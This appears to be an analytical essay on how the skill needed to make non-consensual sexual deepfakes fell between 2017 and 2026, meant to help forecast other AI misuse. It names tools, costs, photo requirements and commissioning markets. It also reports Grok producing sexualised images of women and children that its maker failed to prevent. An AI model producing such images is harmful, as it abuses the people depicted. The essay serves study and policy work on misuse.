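# How fast the skill needed to make fake sexual images fell, and what it says about forecasting other AI misuse

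## The test case and the technology behind it

Non-consensual synthetic imagery means computer-made sexual images or videos of a real person who did not agree to them. Newspapers usually call it deepfake pornography. Campaigners dislike that name because the word "pornography" falsely implies consent, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains. The victims are overwhelmingly women. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) analysed the people shown on the five largest websites for such videos and found no men.

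"Deepfake" combines "fake" and "deep learning", the kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. A Reddit user took the word as a username and on 2 November 2017 opened a forum of the same name where members put the faces of actresses onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Making such a video then took technical knowledge, an expensive graphics card, hundreds of pictures and days of computing. In the first week of 2026, people on the social network X were getting sexualised versions of women's photographs by typing a short request to a chatbot.

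The skill threshold fell between those two dates. This threshold is the least time, expertise, computing power and money that a stated share of a stated group needs to produce a result of a stated quality. The group of most interest is unskilled actors, meaning people with ordinary computer habits, no training in programming, machine learning or image editing, and no expert helper. Forecasters who work on AI misuse often have to estimate when these people will be able to do something harmful that experts can already do. This is one of the few finished cases they can learn from.

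### Why this case suits a forecaster

The start of this misuse can be dated more closely than most, because the forum's opening date is on record and journalists were writing about it within weeks. Ding and colleagues frame the history with the Reddit face swaps of December 2017 and the flood of chatbot-made images on X in December 2025. Over those eight years, making fake sexual images went from a hobby for people comfortable with code to something that required no technical knowledge. A forecaster can therefore study the whole fall in the skill required.

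It also happened in the open. Sellers advertised prices, forums displayed their membership, and app makers boasted about their traffic. Deeptrace, the Amsterdam company where Ajder and colleagues worked, counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and 14,678 about seven months later, 96 percent of them pornographic. Someone trying to make a pathogen with an AI model's help would not leave this kind of public record.

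Most of this evidence, though, measures how many images people made, not how hard they were to make, and the first can change much faster than the second. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images of every kind that Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, posted on X. Grok posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk drew attention to its image editing on 31 December 2025, and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the next nine. Fatimah reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) that an "edit image" button had arrived in late December, so part of the growth may reflect an easier tool, but most of it probably came from publicity. What a user needed to know hardly changed over New Year, so using the number of images to estimate the skill threshold would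 greatly overstate how far it fell.

The second weakness is selection bias, which more careful counting can't remove. People study this case because the skill threshold fell so far. A capability that stayed with experts for those eight years would have caused no scandal and produced much less data. This case is therefore useful for learning how such a fall can unfold, but it is poor evidence of how often falls happen.

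### Fakes made by hand before 2017

Fake nudes are much older than the Reddit forum. In April 1998 the Los Angeles Times reported on online businesses that sold nude pictures of celebrities, "including many pictures that are fakes" (*‘Melrose Place’ Star Hopes to Pull Plug on Sex Sites*). Van Wagner (2004) thought most of these pasted-together pictures were laughable, but that the fakes were improving as Photoshop spread (*The Fake Detective*). People who weren't celebrities were targets too. *The most urgent threat of deepfakes isn’t politics. It’s porn* (Abram, 2020) describes a law graduate in Perth whose social media photographs somebody first edited into nude pictures and later turned into deepfake videos. A woman who tried to run for president of Rwanda in 2017 said opponents had used nudes altered in Photoshop to silence her.

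Amateurs could already make fake nude photos before AI, and two estimates from 2019 suggest how much skill it took. Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* said that a skilled editor needed several minutes to turn a clothed portrait into a realistic nude by hand. The app's programmer told Vice that anyone could do it very well in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials. He was defending his product, and "very well" is doubtful. Still, if both estimates are even roughly right, AI saved skilled editors little time on each picture and mainly removed the need to learn editing. People could also avoid learning by paying a skilled person to make the fake, which was possible long before AI. Video is different because replacing a face convincingly in every frame by hand was work for a professional effects studio, so amateurs had almost no ability to do it themselves before AI.

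### Training a model and running it

All four kinds of system described below are trained models, and the difference between training a model and running one matters to much of this history. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the software turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers over very many examples until the outputs are right. Running the model means using the finished file to produce an output from a new input.

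Training the model is the hard part of making a deepfake. *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), a primer for NATO's centre on strategic communications, lists what training required at the time: a good collection of example data, graphics processors at a few thousand dollars each (researchers at the frontier used up to eight), people able to design the model and manage the process, and software, which was mostly free. The result is "simply a small piece of software". It costs little to copy, a programmer with no background in machine learning can use it, and it can be built into an app for people who cannot program. Hwang concludes that a few technically sophisticated people can equip many novices.

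That last step, packaging, turns a method that needs expertise into a product that people can use without it. This matters a great deal for forecasting because one competent person with a motive can lower the skill everyone else needs, even if the population's average skill stays the same.

How a model is distributed affects what its users need and who can stop them. Anyone with a suitable computer and some patience with software can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them outside the maker's control, and the maker cannot take the file back. Open weights also permit fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a person, style or subject. Fine-tuning costs little because the maker has already paid for the expensive original training.

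A hosted service, by contrast, runs the model on the operator's machines, and the user needs only a browser or a phone. The operator can refuse requests, charge for them or shut the service down. Nudification services, which are websites, bots or apps that turn an uploaded photograph into a fake nude or sexual image, are usually hosted. The two routes can overlap, because a hosted service can run an open-weight model that somebody else trained. Ding and colleagues note that current nudification services advertise their use of generative AI without naming the underlying model, and they know of no study that traces which models power which services. Without that evidence, it is hard to say which model release lowered the skill threshold.

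### Four kinds of system

**Face-swapping networks** came first. In the original design, one part of the network learns to compress any face into a short description of its pose, expression and lighting. Two other parts each learn to draw one particular person from that description. The software compresses the performer's face, then uses the part that draws the victim to produce the victim's face with the performer's expression. Repeating this for every frame gives a video. The user had to supply an existing video, a large set of pictures of both people and a powerful graphics card, and had to be able to get research-grade code working. Vice reported in late 2017 that the process required hundreds of images and days of processing. Each network could draw only the two people it had been trained on, so each new victim meant training again. Early hosted services removed the need for a graphics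 card but still had to train on each new victim. One that Ajder and colleagues examined in 2019 required 250 photographs of the target and took two days.

**Image-to-image networks** repaint part of a photograph and leave the rest alone. The ones in this record used adversarial training, in which one network produces pictures, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the competition improves both. The developer trains the system once, on pictures of many people, and it then works on people who weren't in the training pictures. That moved nearly all the effort from the user to the developer. DeepNude, the desktop application that Vice wrote about in June 2019, installed like any other program and needed only one photograph and about 30 seconds on a normal computer. The results varied widely, and it failed altogether with some photographs.

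The app's maker had started studying the basics of AI only about two years earlier, and trained the system on more than 10,000 pictures. The app used an openly published method from the University of California, Berkeley, which, as The Next Web (2019) noted, turned black-and-white images into colour. The maker told Vice that the idea came from seeing such networks change daytime photographs into night-time ones. In his newsletter, Import AI (2019), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, took the app as a sign of a wider problem. Such tools are fairly easy to put together once pre-trained networks are available, and Clark thought the field's publication habits guaranteed that these networks would be available.

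**Diffusion models** spread widely from 2022. In training, the computer adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description, an existing picture, or both. A description could be enough for a famous person whose face appeared often in the training data. For a private person, the user had to supply photographs, but fine-tuning methods published in 2022 worked with only three to five. Much fine-tuning followed, and Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 downloadable "deepfake" variants of open-weight image models, most of them sexual.

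The skill threshold did not fall steadily. A person who wanted to run and fine-tune a diffusion model at home in 2022 needed more skill than a person who had installed DeepNude three years before. The extra effort produced better pictures and allowed a much wider choice of what they showed. The threshold fell again when nudification services hid the technical steps from users. Ding and colleagues write that by 2026 any non-technical user could upload a single photograph and have a result within minutes. Whether the threshold rose or fell between 2019 and 2022 therefore depends on the image quality required, which is why the definition above mentions a stated quality.

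**General chatbots that edit images** require the least from the user, who provides a picture and a request in ordinary words. In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, a comment on the Grok case from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Fedorczyk calls the mechanism "extremely straightforward". Users didn't have to find a special website or install anything new, because the tool was already part of a social network they used for other things. Unlike DeepNude, it was built as a general image editor, and undressing people was one of the edits the company failed to prevent.

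The number of people whose photographs Grok altered is less certain than headlines suggest. Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated a total of about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and many of the images would not pass for the nudes that DeepNude was built to make. The group also did not look at the requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures made from text alone. The episode is strong evidence that users needed to know little, but weaker evidence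 of how convincing the results were.

### The two questions

The first question is whether anyone could have forecast this fall from what was known at the time. The direction was fairly easy to foresee. Hwang wrote in May 2020 that simple manipulations would become increasingly accessible, and DeepNude's maker told Vice that if he did not build the app, someone else would within a year. But a ministry deciding when to have a law ready, or a school deciding when to warn parents, needs a forecast that gives a specific outcome, a date and a probability.

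The second question is whether we can generalise from this case to other capabilities. Hwang's point about a few experts equipping many novices and Clark's about pre-trained networks are not specific to sexual images. If they are right, a similar fall in the skill needed should be possible wherever the difficult part of a task can be put into a file and copied. However, fake images may be an unusually favourable case, because the whole task happens on a computer, users lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, and they can see at a glance whether it worked.

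## Defining the threshold so that it can be dated

Nobody can date the moment when making a fake sexual image became "easy", because the word doesn't specify who is making the image, how good it has to be, how often the attempt has to work, or how much time, money and equipment the maker has. Two people who make different assumptions about these conditions can disagree by twenty years about when it happened without either getting a fact wrong.

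People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have the same problem. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "gate" for the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. It compares the actor's own money, expertise and equipment to rungs on a ladder up to the gate, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. This definition specifies the outcome and the actor but puts no number on "feasible", so a forecaster still has to add a success rate.

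### Building the definition

A definition of the threshold should first specify a group that a researcher could sample, such as "adults who use a phone every day and have never programmed" rather than "bad actors". It also needs a quality standard that two judges could apply and mostly agree on, such as "people who know the woman recognise her in the picture".

The success rate can mean either the share of people who succeed or the share of attempts that work. Suppose a tool works on one photograph in ten. Someone with a single photograph of the victim has a 10 percent chance of success, but someone with ten photographs has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if the failures are independent. The definition therefore has to state how many photographs and tries it allows. The time limit has to include finding the tool and learning to use it, which can take far longer than running it. The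 definition also needs a rule about outside help.

Call the group G, the quality standard Q, the budget of time, money, equipment and help B, and the required share of people s. The threshold date is then

t* = the earliest date t at which p(G, Q, B, t) ≥ s

where p is the share of the group who get at least one result of quality Q within budget B. The skill threshold itself is the same relation solved for a different unknown: fix the date and look for the smallest budget with which a share s succeeds. Since p can fall again if a tool disappears, a careful forecaster also says how long it has to stay above s.

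One way to define the threshold is the point at which half of adults with ordinary computer habits can turn one clothed photograph of a woman into a recognisable nude within an hour, on a home computer and without help. DeepNude roughly meets this definition, which puts the date at about June 2019. The date is somewhat uncertain because DeepNude's results varied so much.

Changing one part of the definition can change the date. If the person has a day instead of an hour, Photoshop and a few hours of tutorials may be enough, which would put the date before 2017, provided DeepNude's programmer was right about how fast people learn. If the person may pay an editor, the date could be as early as the 1990s, when websites were already selling faked nudes of celebrities. If the person has only a phone, the date moves later, because DeepNude was a desktop program. It also moves later, perhaps by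 several years, if nearly every photograph has to work. If the group is programmers willing to train a network themselves, they could have used AI from 2017, when the Berkeley researchers published the method that DeepNude used.

The right version depends on who is using it. A school worried about its pupils needs the version with the phone, and a police force looking for paid editors needs the version that allows payment.

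Computing power probably matters least of these limits now. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing needed for deepfake, sexual extortion and voice-cloning campaigns modelled on real cases, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would meet even the highest estimates. Puri assumed that fairly small models work well enough, and notes that nobody has fully proved this for every campaign. The assumption is safe for still nudes, as DeepNude showed.

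### Five events that people run together

A headline that AI "can now" fake something may refer to any of these:

1. An expert can do it.
2. The code is public.
3. A novice can buy it, by paying somebody else for the finished fake.
4. A novice can do it alone.
5. Many novices do it.

Years can pass between the first demonstration of a technique, the release of public code for it, and the point when novices can use it. In lip-synced video, for example, a person appears to speak words they never said. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers made a high-quality fake of Barack Obama in 2017 by training a network on nearly two million frames of his weekly addresses. Public code that could fit new speech to an existing video of somebody else followed in 2020. Yet when Mehta and colleagues asked 39 students to make a talking fake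 with any tool they could find, about half produced neither a fake picture nor a fake voice, and most couldn't use the public code in the time they had.

The order isn't fixed either. People could buy fake nude photographs before any code for making them was public. Buying a fake can also be hard to distinguish from making one alone, since somebody who uploads pictures to a website and gets a video back two days later may not know whether a person or a program made it. The distinction still matters to a forecaster, because a human seller can refuse, has limited time and may later talk to the police. Using a paid app counts here as making a fake alone, since the user needs no helper.

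In a white paper for the Family Online Safety Institute, Rochman (2025) writes that users of nudification apps need no technical skills or Photoshop expertise and can pay as little as $0.31 an image. This describes the product, but finding out what share of ordinary people succeed with it requires a trial. The usual evidence from the early years is a journalist's own attempt, which tests only one person.

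Besides skill, widespread use depends on publicity, motive, fear of punishment, and whether the tool is built into an app people already use. The surge of Grok images over New Year 2026 is an example. Dating the threshold by a scandal therefore tends to put it too late, while dating it by code releases tends to put it too early.

### What "convincing" means

The quality standard is the hardest part to pin down, because "convincing" describes a viewer's reaction. In the usual experiment, researchers show people a mixture of real and fake items, often half and half, and ask which is which. Guessing gets 50 percent. So does calling everything real, which catches no fakes at all, and for that reason psychologists also report a measure called sensitivity:

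d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of fakes that viewers call fake, F is the share of real items they call fake, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of zero means viewers can't tell fakes from real items.

In the earlier research, people's accuracy at spotting fakes depended heavily on the material. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews video experiments with accuracies from 58 to 89 percent. In one study, accuracy was 71 percent on "easy" fakes and 25 percent on "very difficult" ones. With still images of many kinds, participants in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) were right 61.3 percent of the time.

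Portraits of invented people could already fool most viewers several years ago. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 2,203 students faces from a 2020 generator, after removing those with visible defects, and the students were right 49 percent of the time. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used a newer version of the same generator in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Ordinary viewers spotted about 30 percent of the synthetic faces, and people with exceptional face-recognition skills spotted 41 percent. About five minutes of training on typical flaws helped both groups.

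Detection hasn't become steadily harder since then. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits made with two chatbots available in July 2025, and they were right 85.2 percent of the time. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), 110 viewers were right 43 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Both teams used ChatGPT to make invented faces and took their real photographs from the same public collection.

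One likely reason for the gap is that Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and sharpness of each synthetic image to match a real photograph, so viewers couldn't rely on those differences. Kim and Kim's participants did somewhat better if they relied on texture or a painting-like look, clues that such adjustments might remove. The two groups of viewers also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation. If it is even partly right, it matters for the skill threshold, because somebody has to make those adjustments. A novice who uses the chatbot's output unedited may end up closer to Kim and Kim's result.

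The quality standard should also specify whether it applies to a typical result or to the best of several, because some AI images are much harder to detect than others. Viewers in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) correctly identified 76 percent of AI images, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32 to 99 percent. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose difficult images, and 165 users were right 54 percent of the time. Someone who makes twenty fakes and keeps the most convincing one is making a similar selection, which takes no technical skill.

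A fake of a real person is harder to pass off as real, since viewers may know the face. In their second experiment, Kramer and colleagues showed 115 people real and synthetic pictures of celebrities, and the viewers were right 52 percent of the time, with a d′ of 0.10. Knowing the celebrity's face well didn't help them catch fakes. The estimated detection rate was 29 percent for the most familiar faces and 34 percent for the least familiar. Another 127 people, who saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real, were right 58 percent of the time, with a d′ of 0.46. Friends and colleagues know a face from life and might do better. The pictures were clothed head shots, though, and a fake nude also shows a body that few viewers could compare with the real one.

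The evidence on video is more mixed. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 1,901 students face-manipulated clips from a 2020 collection, and the students were right 63 percent of the time. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, got almost the same figure, 62.5 percent, from 973 American adults watching silent everyday scenes made with the leading generators of late 2025. The similar figures don't show that video fakes failed to improve over those five years, because the older clips put altered faces into real footage and the newer ones were entirely synthetic.

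In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found that 87 viewers identified as fake 43 percent of the videos made from a written description and 79 percent of those made by animating a still picture. Somebody faking a video of a private person has to start from a picture, so the 79 percent figure is the relevant one here. But there were only six clips of each kind, and different models made them, so the gap may come from the models. None of the clips tested whether viewers recognised somebody they knew.

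In *SynthForensics* (2026), viewers saw synthetic videos of people beside real footage. They marked the synthetic clip as fake only 40.2 percent of the time, but rated it the more realistic of the two in only 23.8 percent of comparisons. Many therefore noticed a difference without concluding that the clip was fake.

To compare results like these, one can divide the share of fakes that viewers called real by the share of genuine items they called real. A ratio of 1 means they called both real at the same rate.

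| What viewers judged | Called the fake real | Called the genuine item real | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented faces, 2020 generator (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 69% | 67% | 1.03 |
| Face-manipulated video, 2020 collection (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Images of many kinds, by 2023 (*Seeing is not always believing*) | 44% | 67% | 0.66 |
| Images from diffusion models, by early 2025 (*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*) | 24% | 74% | 0.32 |
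| Celebrities, 2025 (Kramer and colleagues) | 68% | 70% | 0.97 |
| Celebrities beside two real photographs, 2025 (Kramer and colleagues) | 44% | 62% | 0.71 |
| Video from a written description, 2025 (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 64% | 0.89 |
| Video from a still picture, 2025 (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 21% | 64% | 0.33 |

The ratio doesn't rise with the date. What the picture shows, how the researchers prepared it and what viewers could compare it with seem to matter at least as much as the year. A fake might count as convincing if the ratio is at least 0.7 among viewers who know the person and have real photographs beside the fake. The exact figure is arbitrary, but researchers could test whether a fake meets it.

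Viewers in laboratory studies also know that some of the items are fake. Someone who gets a picture in a group chat has had no such warning and will probably be easier to fool. The caption can also do much to persuade people that a fake is real. Paris and Donovan (2019), in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, point out that deception has never required advanced technology, because people have managed it with lookalikes, relabelled footage and ordinary editing software. If the standard is that somebody believes the fake, the threshold may have been crossed well before AI.

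### Harm without deception

All of this assumes that a fake does its damage by being believed, which many philosophers and legal scholars think is mostly wrong for sexual fakes. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) traces the argument through work by Öhman, De Ruiter, Story and Jenkins, and Lorca, who hold that the central wrong is making and circulating a sexual representation of someone without consent, even when every viewer knows the image is fabricated. Mahr's example is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, the target of a fake pornographic video in 2018. Few people believed the video was real, but she still received a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats.

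Public opinion also supports this. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults and found that labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make people judge it less wrong, although the same label made them more lenient towards non-pornographic fakes. The survey measured what onlookers condemn, not what victims suffer, but the result would be surprising if people thought the harm lay in the deception.

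Some of the harm still depends on people thinking the image might be real. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in a briefing on criminalising the creation of such images, list reputational, professional and economic damage among the risks. An employer who can't tell whether a picture is real may act on the suspicion, and a blackmailer's threat is stronger if the victim's family might believe the image.

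So a forecaster needs two quality standards. A recognisable fake is one in which people can tell who it is meant to be. A convincing fake also passes for a real photograph or video. The recognisable standard suits most of the abuse in this history, and it gives earlier dates, since DeepNude's uneven pictures could meet it in 2019 even where they would have fooled nobody. But a face cut from a magazine and glued onto a pornographic photograph is recognisable too, so this standard alone would put the threshold before home computers. The definition also needs some minimum of photographic realism, and where to set it is a matter of judgment.

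### What happened when students tried

Mehta and colleagues ran the kind of trial the definition requires. They knew of no earlier study of whether novices could make deepfakes. Researchers in biology and computer security have since run trials with novices too.

The researchers recruited students through a university mailing list and sorted them into four groups: those who had taken only introductory computing courses, those who had taken several computing courses, those who had studied machine learning, and those trained in visual effects. Each student had two hours to make a video of a member of the research team speaking a sentence he had never recorded. They were given about three hours of footage of him and a six-second clip of someone else speaking the sentence.

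In the first session, the students could use any tool they could find, and 9 of 39 (23.1 percent) produced a fake with both picture and sound. In the second, the researchers provided instructions for two free programs, one for the voice and one for the lips, and 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) succeeded. The samples are small, so the 95 percent intervals are wide, at about 13 to 38 percent for the first session and about 41 to 74 percent for the second.

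"Succeeded" here means only that the student finished a fake using suitable tools. Five examiners in their twenties, who knew that the videos might be fake, judged every result fake when picture and sound played together. The second session's videos were closer to convincing. The examiners saw no distortion in them with the sound off, but the voices only vaguely resembled the target's and the lips were slightly out of sync. More than half of these students therefore met the standard of a finished fake once they knew which tools to use, but nobody in either session met the standard of a convincing one.

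Mehta and colleagues conclude that finding the right tool was the main obstacle. The students' requests for help don't obviously support this. Of the 28 requests in the first session, about four concerned finding a tool and about half concerned getting code to run. But people who have settled on a poor tool may not know to ask for a better one. Of the 15 students who made a fake video in that session, only one had used the lip program that the researchers later gave everyone.

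The comparison between the sessions has two weaknesses. Everyone in the second session had already spent two hours on the problem in the first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Ten people also didn't come back for the second session. Even if all ten had failed, the second success rate would have been 43.6 percent instead of 58.6, still well above the first session's 23.1, so the dropouts alone can't account for the rise.

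The result is harder to apply to unskilled actors. Every participant had taken at least one course in computing or visual effects, and a researcher gave directions to anyone stuck for ten minutes. The footage was also unusually good, with the target always facing the camera. These conditions should make the success rate higher than the general public would achieve. But the students had only two hours, and many said they could have finished with more time. Two in five also lost motivation, and a stalker might be more persistent.

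The largest difference is the task. A talking video needs a convincing voice and moving face, with the two in sync, while a fake nude photograph needs only a convincing still image. By April 2023, people who wanted only a still image had been able to use packaged tools for years, so the trial is weak evidence of how many people could have made a fake nude photograph.

When enough people succeed, a trial like this also shows only that the threshold had been reached by then, not when. The lip program had been public since 2020, so a similar group who knew about it might have done as well up to three years before the study appeared. An earlier trial with a lower success rate would be needed to limit how far back the threshold could lie.

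## The record from 2017 to 2021

Mehta and colleagues knew of no earlier trial when they published theirs in 2023, so nobody can say what share of ordinary people could have made a fake in 2018 or 2020. The evidence from those years is thinner, consisting of products, the prices sellers charged, and attempts by individuals on known dates.

Unskilled people could make fake nude photographs with AI about two years before they could make fake videos on similar terms, so the two need separate histories. News reports from the period often called both "deepfakes", which makes the gap easy to miss.

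### Home-made video

*AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 11 December 2017) described the first AI-made fake sexual videos on Reddit. Their maker told Cole he was a programmer interested in machine learning, not a professional researcher, and had built his software from free, openly published components. He used hundreds of pictures of each face, which are easy to find for a film star.

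The necessary hardware was already affordable. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told Cole that a decent consumer graphics card could do the work in hours and that an ordinary processor would need days. Cole thought anyone with a working knowledge of deep learning could have put the program together, but very few people had that knowledge in 2017. Even someone who had it produced videos that looked good only at a glance. In the one Cole described most fully, the actress was recognisable, but a box sometimes appeared around her face, and her eyes and mouth didn't quite match the words.

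FakeApp, a program that ran the face-swapping method for its user, appeared in mid-January 2018, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018). By 25 January the forum had 15,000 members, and anyone who could install the application could now use the technology, according to The Next Web (2018). This fall in the skill needed, about six weeks after Cole's first report, was the fastest of the period. FakeApp's maker claimed more than 120,000 downloads by March.

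The Next Web's verdict was too generous, because although FakeApp removed the need to write code, its users still had to find a large set of pictures, own a suitable computer and wait while the network trained. Vice wrote that enthusiasts were making their own videos "with varying success". The number of downloads doesn't show how many succeeded, because it includes people who gave up.

Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) relayed a late-January finding that users of the app were making fake videos of female friends and acquaintances, using pictures from the women's social media accounts. A year later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) described a video in which somebody had put a woman's face onto a performer's body so seamlessly that her smile looked convincing. So at least a few people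 could make a good fake of a private person by January 2019. The articles don't establish how skilled those people were or how many others had tried and failed.

### What reporters managed

Reporters' own attempts are the best record of what making a video involved, because some wrote down the time, the cost and what went wrong. In March 2018 a New York Times reporter tried the new tools on their own face for *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018) and found it relatively easy to swap faces with few visible traces. In June 2019 the journalism institute Poynter (2019) wrote that its staff had also tried to make a deepfake and "failed miserably", and that extracting the pictures for a believable fake took several days and a lot of server space.

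The most detailed account is Lee's *I created my own deepfake* (2019). Lee, a technology reporter at Ars Technica, put the face of an android from *Star Trek* onto Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress. The job took two weeks and cost $552. According to the Daily Dot (2019), Lee collected hours of video, cut it down to seven minutes of Zuckerberg and nine of the android, and removed poor images by hand until about 4,800 were left. He then trained the network for a week on a rented computer with four data-centre graphics chips.

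The $552 was rent for the computer, at about 82 cents per chip per hour. Somebody who already owned one comparable chip could have avoided the bill, but the same training might have taken about four weeks instead of one. Money and time were therefore partly interchangeable, but patience and some comfort with computers were harder to replace. Lee was not an unskilled actor in the sense used here, although he called himself a neophyte, because renting and running a remote Linux machine is well beyond what ordinary computer users do.

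The two articles also differ on how convincing the video was. Lee thought it "fairly convincing", though he admitted that it missed some facial details and had flaws around the edges. The Daily Dot called it "far from convincing". Neither tested it on viewers who had to decide whether it was real, so there is no agreement on the quality of the period's best-documented attempt, even though its price is known precisely.

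Reuters came closer to testing quality. *Making a ‘deepfake’* (Baker, 2019) describes how the agency filmed one colleague speaking English and another speaking French, then had a London start-up rebuild the English speaker's mouth to fit the French words, which took only a few hours. When Baker sent the clip to other colleagues, those who knew about the project quickly found faults in the sound and the mouth shapes. Those who didn't know felt uneasy but struggled to say what was wrong. This suggests what specialists could do in early 2019 with a willing subject whom Reuters had asked to keep still.

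A forecaster can learn something from such attempts because the best-documented ones give a date and the full cost. They also include failures, which product advertisements never do. If Poynter had not reported its failure, every attempt in this group would count as at least a partial success.

One person's attempt is very weak evidence about a population. If one reporter tries once and succeeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate among similar people runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, and if the reporter fails, it runs from 0 to 97.5 percent. These intervals hold only if the reporter resembles the group in question, and most reporters differ from it in some ways that make success more likely and others that make it less likely.

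Reporters who make deepfakes usually choose a harmless subject, which makes the work easier. Lee picked two faces with hours of good footage, and the New York Times reporter and the Reuters team could film as much as they liked. A man who wanted to fake a video of a former girlfriend in 2018 might have had only forty photographs of her, with sunglasses hiding her eyes in half of them. Reporters also get help that he lacked. Ars Technica gave Lee working time and a computing budget of $1,000, and a start-up did the difficult part for Reuters.

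On the other hand, reporters stop when they have a story. The Zuckerberg video was Lee's first attempt, as The Daily Dot noted, whereas a person with a grudge or an obsession could practise for months. Editors can also use either outcome, running an alarming article if the attempt succeeds or a reassuring one if it fails. It is therefore hard to say whether reporters' attempts date the threshold too early or too late. They are probably most reliable as evidence of the equipment and computing time needed, which depend least on the person making the attempt.

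### Paying for a video

People who lacked the skill to make a fake sexual video could pay someone else to do it. Around the end of 2019, a reporter for Vice's *I Paid $30 to Create a Deepfake Porn of Myself* messaged several sellers on a face-swapping forum and got a reply that evening. The reporter sent a 13-second phone clip of their own face and a link to an existing pornographic video. Sample stills arrived the next morning, and the finished video followed.

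The clip mattered because most public software still needed hundreds of photographs of the target, and few people have that many of one ordinary person. A 13-second clip at the usual 30 frames a second contains about 390 pictures. The need for so many photographs had protected most private people, but by late 2019 a short clip from a social media account could supply them.

Lee spent more than eighteen times as much as this buyer in roughly the same months. The seller already knew how to do the work, and he told the reporter that more videos of the same face would be cheaper because the network had already learned it. Commissioning let many customers use one person's skill and equipment. By the end of 2019 at the latest, anyone willing to pay a stranger could get a fake video by sending a message and $30.

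The seller could have refused, but he never asked whether the person in the clip had agreed, and the reporter had not implied that she or he had. Other creators on the forum set different limits. One made videos of "random girls" as long as everyone shown looked clearly adult, but asked for no proof of age. Another wouldn't make pornography at all and used the forum to learn how to make parodies. He said he had joined this forum because members of other deepfake communities tended to tell beginners to read the documentation. A forum like this gave beginners free expert help, so it is sometimes debatable whether a given user acted without help.

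Volkert and Ajder (2020), in *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, published the widest survey of this market. The two investigators, from the security firm Nisos and from Deeptrace, went through hundreds of marketplaces, forums and chat rooms and found three ways to get a deepfake:

- Free public software. Most of it required some programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor, which shut out many amateurs, although tutorials and chat groups helped some of them.
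- Websites where customers uploaded pictures and later received a video. The investigators couldn't always tell whether software or a hidden employee did the work.
- Individual sellers, whose prices varied greatly and who often settled terms in private messages.

The websites and the sellers mostly depended on the free software. Users of the pornography sites also shared networks already trained on particular celebrities, which let beginners skip training, the slowest step. Faking a celebrity therefore took less skill than faking a private person, though nobody measured how much less.

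Volkert and Ajder concluded that there was little public demand for deepfakes outside pornography, partly because the free tools' output was too poor for fraud. They believed academic and industrial laboratories had arguably reached the necessary quality but hadn't released their methods. Both worked for companies that sell protection against such threats, so their finding of low criminal demand is more believable because it ran against their employers' interest. However, they searched mainly in English, and they acknowledged that sellers might be using private channels they couldn't see.

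Volkert and Ajder surveyed more than 200 dark-web markets, forums and channels and found just one notable seller of deepfakes, who charged less for fake nudes than for videos. The lower price is consistent with photographs taking less work than videos, but a single seller's price list is weak evidence.

### Photographs

DeepNude went on sale about eighteen months after Cole's first report. Vice dated the website and the downloadable program to 23 June 2019, but the makers later said they had launched the software several months before, so the interval may be a little shorter.

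A free version put a large watermark across the picture, while the $50 version added only a small "FAKE" stamp.

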